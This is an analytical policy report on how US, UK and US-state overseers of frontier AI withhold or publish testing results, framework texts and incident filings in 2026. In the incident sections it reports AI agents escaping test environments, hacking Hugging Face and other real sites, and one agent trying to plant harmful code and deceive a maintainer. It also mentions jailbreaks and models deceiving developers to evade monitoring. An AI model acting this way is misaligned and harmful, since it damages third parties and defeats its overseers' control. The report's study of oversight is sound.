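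If there was a pause, it was only partial. The office published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17 and a joint report with Britain, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23. Both assess Chinese models, as does every other model report since June on NIST's early December list of the office's output. The office also kept issuing general guidance, such as advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

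The Kimi K3 report also gives test results for American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models best at hacking reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public can therefore learn that some American models can carry out most of a simulated network break-in without their safeguards. But the report's text does not identify the models, so the public cannot tell which companies made them or what those companies did about the results.

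An overseer that publishes adverse findings only about foreign companies gives outsiders very little evidence of how it treats domestic ones. There is an innocent explanation, since anyone can download the Chinese models once their developers release the weights, and CAISI needs nobody's permission to write about them. But CAISI also has an obvious political incentive to publish such findings. When it released an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it showed "American AI dominates".

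Classification can't fully explain the gap. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a page that uses the office's new name, gives the office the job of leading *unclassified* evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Something else must be keeping at least some of the American results private. The most likely reasons are the agreements themselves, trade-secret protection and instructions from more senior officials.

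Some members of the president's own party wanted CAISI to publish more. In a letter dated June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Budd accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should have a leading role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

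### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives federal agencies at most 30 days to test new models. A stricter order would have given them 90 days, but Trump postponed it in May, hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported.

The *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy later filed explains the order's two main parts. The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests that officials use to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, so its meaning depends on the classified threshold. The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer that joins asks the government whether its new model is covered. If it is, the government can have exclusive access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" may then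 get the model before the public does.

The NSA, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run the benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter. CAISI is not one of the three agencies, and some officials told the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the cybersecurity agency was fit for the task, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If that agency misses a dangerous model, lack of resources will be at least as plausible an explanation as capture.

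The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On paper, a developer can ignore the framework and release its model. But an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, mainly because of what the government did in the weeks after Trump signed the order.

### Two withdrawn models and a limited release

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy, citing another company's lawsuit over the order, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Five Democratic senators wrote that the models went dark "within hours". The department relied on export controls,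 which no government had used before to control access to an AI model. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented.

The senators' letter of August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026) contains the fullest public timeline. The department first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. It negotiated privately with Anthropic for eighteen days. On June 26 it let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Nobody has published the names of those partners or the criteria for choosing them.

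OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, after discussions with the administration. Protect Democracy describes this as a private agreement to supply only customers the government had vetted. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9.

A "narrow" jailbreak sounds less serious than the universal jailbreaks that government testers had earlier found in both companies' systems. The companies fixed those quietly, but this time the government took the models away from everybody. The difference may be justified, since a small flaw in a model that can break into networks could matter more than a large one in a weaker model. Outsiders cannot judge whether it is, because the government has not disclosed what the jailbreak did or whether other companies' models had similar flaws.

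These events also made "voluntary" requests harder to refuse. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon has good reason to accept a request from the same officials, whatever the order says about licensing.

### The framework that officials finished but didn't release

The administration met its August 1 deadline for the framework. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but declined to describe its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and its thresholds are classified but the framework was not. The official reportedly said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

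Company representatives came to Washington the next day to discuss the framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the text they discussed the current draft, so it was unclear even then whether it was final. *Fortune* reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers had no comparable chance to see the draft.

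Semafor reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that members of Congress needed it because they were trying to write their own rules for frontier AI. According to The Next Web, the coalition also said that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Secrecy has this effect even if nobody intends it, because a small company that cannot read the rules cannot design a model or plan a release date around them, while its largest competitors can.

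### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that says its mission is to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the order against Anthropic. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part or invited to take part. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and the government share information about security flaws. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July under the same executive order. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

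The group asked the agencies for faster handling because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and officials were presumably applying the framework each time. By the time an ordinary FOIA case ended, several more models would have gone through a process that outsiders could not examine. The cyber director's office replied that it would miss the normal 20-day deadline because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

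On September 1 the group sued all four and asked for a preliminary injunction. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the supporting statements, including one from California state senator Josh Becker. Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages, faster than critics expected. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly", presents the first page as typical of the rest, most of which the government had withheld.

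The two sides then reached an agreement, and on September 15 Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for a list of every participating company. On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement.

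The government did supply an index, a document agencies use in FOIA cases to describe each withheld record and the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny reported what the index contained.

| Withheld records | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed | Government's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (other statutes) and 5 (internal advice) | The framework, as a Word document |
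| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| 28 messages to AI companies, all emails except one Commerce Department letter | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (business information) | Identify trusted partners cleared for early access, drawn from confidential customer lists |

The government also maintained that it could not separate out a single passage for release.

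### What an outsider can learn from an index

According to the dates in the index, officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, the day before some of them regained access to Mythos 5 and more than five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore deciding who could use the most powerful models before it had finished writing the rules for those decisions. The last message is from mid-September, so the practice continued well after the June emergency ended.

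The reason for withholding the partners' names also suggests how they were chosen. If officials drew the names from companies' customer lists, the companies probably proposed their own customers and the government approved them. That makes it less likely that officials gave access to their friends, although they could still have struck names off a list. An organisation with no existing relationship with a developer would probably have had little chance of becoming a partner.

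The government pointed only to the draft executive order to show its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy had complained that nobody would name a statute behind either programme, and none appears in the index. Officials may be relying on the president's own authority, or a wider search might have found a legal memo. The index also contains no record matching the GOLD EAGLE terms. Officials may never have given companies written terms, or the search may have missed them.

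In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it partly as classified information, saying that its release "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The index doesn't show why these accounts differ. The official may have spoken imprecisely, the seven pages may include a few classified details, or someone may have classified the document after the official spoke. Executive Order 13526 allows that even after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

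The use of Exemption 3 is also puzzling. The government based it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. It is not obvious how that law covers rules that officials wrote themselves, unless the rules repeat something a company supplied.

All of this depends on descriptions by the agencies that want to keep the records secret. An outsider cannot check whether a message on the list contains only customers' names or also a complaint from a company, a threat from an official or a favour. A judge can check by reading the records in private, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by November 6.

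### The government's reasons, and its critics' suspicions

Officials have real reasons for keeping parts of the system secret. The *Journal* linked the reported pause at CAISI to fears that criminals or hostile states could use new models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it on the government's tests. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a public list of trusted partners which organisations held a powerful hacking tool that nobody else had yet. The five senators, though critical, accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns.

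These are strong reasons to keep thresholds, test questions and partners' names secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the steps of a review, its legal basis or a company's right to appeal. For example, a hostile state would gain very little from knowing that a developer has ten days to challenge a decision.

The reporting on a serious security failure in July also showed how much a company can safely publish. OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts these publications with the government's silence, since outsiders don't know whether the federal framework tests for this kind of escape. In *The New Secret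 White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

Critics also suspect that officials reward friends and punish opponents. Before the June order, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days, which Transformer attributed partly to hostility towards Anthropic. Protect Democracy worried that donations might affect how the government treated AI companies, and its request cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes.

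This evidence shows a possible motive, but it does not prove that any testing decision depended on politics. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks and limited OpenAI's new model in the same month, which counts against the suspicion. But it gave Anthropic an order and negotiated with OpenAI. The closed records would help to settle whether the risks justified that difference.

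### Capture and political use are different failures

Critics fear that officials used oversight of Anthropic for political ends, which is different from capture. A captured overseer might let a dangerous model through to please its developer, while an overseer used politically serves the people in power and may block a safe model because its developer has annoyed them. The same office can do both, by protecting one developer and harassing its competitor.

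Testers might find equally serious flaws in models from two companies. Officials could then clear the first model because they hope to work for its maker, and stop the second because its chief executive criticised the president. The public would see one model on sale and another withdrawn for reasons of national security, just as it would if the second model's flaw had been worse and the officials had been honest.

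The remedies for capture and political misuse conflict. To prevent capture, a government might give overseers stronger powers and keep them at a distance from the industry. But stronger powers also make it easier to threaten a company, so preventing political misuse calls for written criteria, notice and a right of appeal. The senators asked about all three, as well as how the government treats companies with comparable models and whether it records the changes it requests informally while a company faces an export control. A company with good lawyers can use appeals to delay an honest decision. But if the government published its criteria and a short reason for each decision, outsiders could at least compare how it treats different companies, which would help them detect both capture and political misuse.

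Leaver's account of lenient regulators assumes that companies complain loudly when an official is too tough. Political misuse also undermines that assumption, because a developer that needs the same officials to approve its next model may stay quiet. The public would then hear neither about dangerous models that officials approved nor about safe ones they blocked.

### The White House Accord and outside auditors

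On September 29, 2026, the administration added another voluntary oversight arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. CAISI's new title also uses the term.

Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, is not among the six companies.

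Outside auditors could give the public a second opinion that doesn't depend on the government, which would be valuable if officials are the problem. But neither deadline is for publishing anything. Unless the commitments or the January standards require publication, people could learn that all six companies have an auditor without learning what any auditor found. They would also have to trust an auditor the company picked, as well as an overseer whose rules they cannot read.

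### The Federal Trade Commission's compulsory demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information from AI companies without their agreement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

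Unlike CAISI, the FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands for documents, so it need not promise secrecy to get them. Executives who testify also face penalties for lying, which makes it riskier to hide a known defect. But investigators must still know what to ask for. The FTC also doesn't normally test models before release, and its job is to find unfair or deceptive business practices, which may have little to do with whether a model can hack a power company.

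The FTC keeps its files private too, and federal law exempts from FOIA the material it obtains by compulsion in an investigation of this kind. But if the commission sues or settles, it normally publishes its allegations and any settlement terms, so outsiders can compare how it treats different companies. If it drops the case, they may learn almost nothing about why. The FTC can also use an investigation to pressure a company, and Anthropic has said that this one could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Because the FTC can compel evidence, it doesn't have to depend on the companies, but that power doesn't protect them if the commission acts for political reasons.

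## Britain's AI Security Institute: publishing some results of voluntary testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as part of the government's science department, tests frontier models. It has no power to demand access, so it sees unreleased models only when developers agree to share them. It now publishes more about American models than CAISI does, and in August 2026 it reported a serious failure of its own.

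### A promise of public accountability

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the government's plans for the institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. The paper said governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", because companies did most of the testing and nobody outside could verify their results. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any model safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It would share its findings "appropriately" with other officials, companies, foreign partners and the public, but the paper did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

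A few months later the institute said it would publish a selection of its results, leave out proprietary or sensitive information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, much as schools keep exam papers secret. Publishing only selected results is harder to defend, because readers can't tell how many bad ones the institute withheld. A count of models tested and serious problems found would help, and it would reveal nothing useful to hackers.

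The institute has also given itself two jobs that can conflict. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after it opened, lists both verifying companies' claims and acting as "a constructive partner" to those companies among the benefits of outside testing. Verifying a claim sometimes means publishing a result that the company dislikes, and the institute has a reason not to publish if it needs access to that company's next model. The institute also pays less than the private sector, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, so its staff may be reluctant to displease companies that could later hire them.

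In February 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that its work did not centre on bias and discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Yet the 2023 plans had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test. The narrower focus probably makes secrecy easier, because officials can much more easily cite security to withhold a result about weapons or hacking than one about biased answers.

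### From unnamed models to named ones

In 2024 the institute reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of four language models from major companies, but it did not name the models or the companies. Late that year, the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports appeared after the companies had released the models.

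The institute published its first public overview, the Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025. The report brought together two years of testing in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Readers can compare such trends with other evaluators' results. For example, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Another tester using different tasks could show that this estimate was too high or too low.

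But a trend describes models as a group. The factsheet says the institute's findings have strengthened safeguards and helped companies decide about releases, but it gives no example that names a company, what the institute found and what the company fixed as a result. Outsiders can therefore check the institute's science much better than its influence on companies, although that influence is better evidence of effective oversight.

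Britain has less reason than the White House to flatter American companies, so politics alone seems less likely to explain why the joint Kimi K3 report doesn't name the American models. Both overseers need the companies' consent for early access, which could explain the omission in both countries.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the institute reported on December 1, 2026, that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test it had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Readers can follow that advice and judge whether it makes sense, but to repeat the test they would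 need the institute's test network and the same access to the models.

Experts can at least examine Inspect, the software the institute uses to run and score tests, because anyone can download it. To judge the results, they would also need to know how hard the testers tried. In an early account of its methods, the institute described a light round of automated tests that takes a few days and a deep round, with human experts, that can take several weeks. A poor hacking score in the light round is only weak evidence that a model can't hack.

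### The tests that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its test systems. AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, had been trying to solve a hacking exercise. Since July 25, some of them had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour.

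A week later, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. Five other models did not overstep in the remaining 44 runs, but the institute's web summary doesn't name them. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The true difference between the models could therefore be much larger or smaller.

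OpenAI made a similar disclosure on the same day, August 4, revealing that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, a private assessor, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a similar case the week before. Neither company ran the British tests, so the institute had to account for them itself.

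The institute gave a fairly full account. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a badly written task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The institute had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

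Outside experts differed on how bad this was. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the private assessor Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and the disclosure the right decision, but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start. In a written statement to Parliament on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI said that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents, including those at the companies. His assessment is harsher than the institute's description of itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices".

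### How much the confession proves

The disclosure embarrassed the institute and named models from two companies whose goodwill it needs. Both made it more damaging to the institute than a critical report on a Chinese model. But the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret, because it had to warn the people whom the agents had contacted and GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place. Some of the activity was public, and a member of the public was already suspicious of the code. When exposure is that likely, even an official who cares only about avoiding punishment has good reason to confess. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just admitted failures of their own, which made a confession less damaging.

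The institute presented the episode partly as a success, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It also described the tests as a "controlled evaluation", although agents had contacted strangers during them. Both the institute and OpenAI stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, which was true and was also what the companies would most have wanted the public to hear.

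The details that nobody forced the institute to publish are better evidence that it can be honest about its own mistakes. GitHub would probably never have learned about the badly written tasks or the outdated judgement on internet access. Disclosing them is much weaker evidence that the industry hasn't captured the institute, because these mistakes look like carelessness, and an overseer can admit carelessness while still softening its findings about companies. A report that a developer had released a model despite the institute's warning would be a better test of its independence.

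The institute's summary also leaves out who approved the open internet access and whether anyone objected. A reviewer with access to internal messages could find out. The institute planned an independent review by METR, the evaluator that later analysed OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, but in August the two were still discussing the review's scope. If it covered only the agents' behaviour, it could miss the human decisions. The institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available.

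### Outside checks on the institute

The institute belongs to a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The Act protects business secrets less than the American one does after *Argus Leader*. An official who withholds information to protect a company's commercial interests must show that release would harm those interests, or would be likely to, and that this outweighs the public's interest in disclosure. The first requirement resembles the harm test that Justice Breyer wanted, and the American exemption has no equivalent of the second. A requester who is refused can complain to an independent commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

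Another exemption protects only information that the government obtained from someone else in confidence, so it should apply more readily to a developer's design documents than to a score the institute measured itself. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's airport deal with Ryanair, a tribunal decided that an agreed contract generally does not count as information obtained from the other party. A requester could use that ruling to argue for seeing the institute's agreements with developers. But the Act completely exempts information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, so a requester is likely to get less as the institute works more closely with the NCSC.

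Committees of MPs have revealed facts about the institute that it had little reason to publicise. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. The committee had no list of these companies to publish. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, it asked the next government to name any developer that failed to submit its models. Such a list would reveal no trade secrets and would show the public whose models the institute had been unable to test before release.

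In November 2026 a successor committee published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praised the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so the report can't be dismissed as an opposition attack.

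The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see the documents it needs. It could read papers that journalists cannot and report on whether the institute spends its money well. An ordinary audit of the accounts tells the public much less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report for the claim that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Auditors who approve the accounts in such a report are vouching for the spending, but have not necessarily checked the number of vulnerabilities.

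### Whether to make testing compulsory

The case for a law became stronger in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute had no legal way to object at any point. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported on October 12 that the administration had withdrawn its request.

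A law requiring developers to submit their models could also help the institute speak more freely, because it would have less to lose by naming them. But if the law didn't include a duty to publish, the institute might learn more while the public still knew as little as before.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview on December 6. He argued that a British law passed without other countries could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and Britain's main leverage over them is its control of access to the British market. A developer facing conflicting demands from a British law and the White House might release its model in Britain later, or not at all. Britain would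 also find it hard to apply its law to a model that a company used only inside its American offices.

These limits are real, but the interruption happened under the voluntary system that Reynolds defends, while the loss of access under a British law is a prediction. The government also has mixed interests, because ministers who want investment from AI companies are responsible for the institute that tests those companies' models. An earlier draft bill would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and moved the institute to arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Independence from ministers could make it easier to publish awkward findings. Parliament would have to ensure that freedom of information law still covered the new body, because it exempted ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research,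 from that law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access by helping private assessors grow and by researching ways to verify what AI systems do. This would make the institute more useful if companies or the US government shut it out again, but only early access can show what an unreleased model can do.

### A secret discovery, confirmed by a second government

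On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use, but did not describe them. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

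Whitehouse's confirmation made it less likely that the NSA had misunderstood or exaggerated the discovery. An expert who has a full mathematical argument can check every step without trusting whoever supplied it. A judgement that a model is safe to release is much harder to check in that way.

The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation adds much only if its own mathematicians worked through the argument instead of relying on an American summary. The NCSC also depends on American intelligence, which would make it awkward to contradict the NSA in public. If it had doubts, it would probably have said nothing, so outsiders are likely to hear many more confirmations than denials.

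Whitehouse also said that there was no immediate threat. A mathematical check can't settle that, because it depends on who else might make the same discovery and how soon. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, while the NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The agencies may have been addressing different audiences, or they may disagree about the danger. Confirming that the discovery is valid also can't show whether the two governments were right to keep it secret, or whether they acted quickly enough once they knew. When they eventually name the algorithms, independent mathematicians will be able to check what Whitehouse said about the discovery, and the public will have a better idea of how far to trust the NCSC's future claims about secret information.

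## California, New York and Illinois: confidential filings with public summaries

Britain's institute decides which results to publish, but three American states have passed laws that require developers to file documents they have written and officials to summarize them for the legislature every year. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Officials do not test models under any of these laws, and most of the documents stay secret.

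The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### One filing's path through California

When a developer uses an unreleased model to write the company's code and assesses whether the model could escape its control and cause a catastrophe, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to send a summary of that assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control.

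The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models the summary should contain. Kwon and Casper add that the office gets none of the underlying test data and cannot independently verify the developer's account.

The developer files the summary through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes. Only staff with a specific need to know may read it. SB 53 exempts the summary from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, so the office can refuse a reporter's request for it. The exemption has no expiry date, so a summary would still be exempt ten years after the company retired the model it covers.

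California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on public access. They wrote that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some passages temporarily, but the exemption covers the whole document and never expires.

Even other officials may not see the summaries about internal use. SB 53 lets the attorney general or the emergency office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the clause doesn't mention these summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the clause as covering reports in general, and the office could argue that a particular legislator needs to know. But on its plain wording, the clause gives legislators no clear way to get the summaries, which are the state's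 most regular source of information about unreleased models.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators replaced the planned public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

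### Incidents and the annual report

A developer must also tell the emergency office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers four events:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
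- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

SB 53 leaves out a lot. It did not cover the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had had none.

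From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public should be able to find the report. Legislators receive it under a general rule for agency reports, and the California State Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) logs such reports and directs readers to a public website.

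The definition is so narrow that the office could truthfully report no incidents after a year in which models broke into several companies. The law also doesn't require the report to cover the summaries about internal use, so those summaries could describe a growing danger for years before anything about it became public.

Federal arrangements could also keep information out of state files. California's office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if companies then report nothing to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires a copy of each incident report. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal testing contract barred a developer from disclosing a result that SB 53 required it to report, the contract would probably prevail.

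### Who can check a redaction

Large developers must themselves publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new model release, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

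For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on how it detects stolen model weights, because a thief could use them to avoid detection. Readers can judge whether that is plausible. A note that the developer removed "proprietary test results" is much harder to judge, because the phrase could describe either a valuable method or a failed test.

In California, no official has to approve a redaction or compare it with the original text. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a badly redacted document presumably isn't compliant, although the law doesn't say so directly. A lawsuit could also reveal the full text, which the company has to keep. Only the attorney general can bring the case, whereas under FOIA any requester can sue over an agency's redactions.

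The attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, which would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Late changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the committee's analysis.

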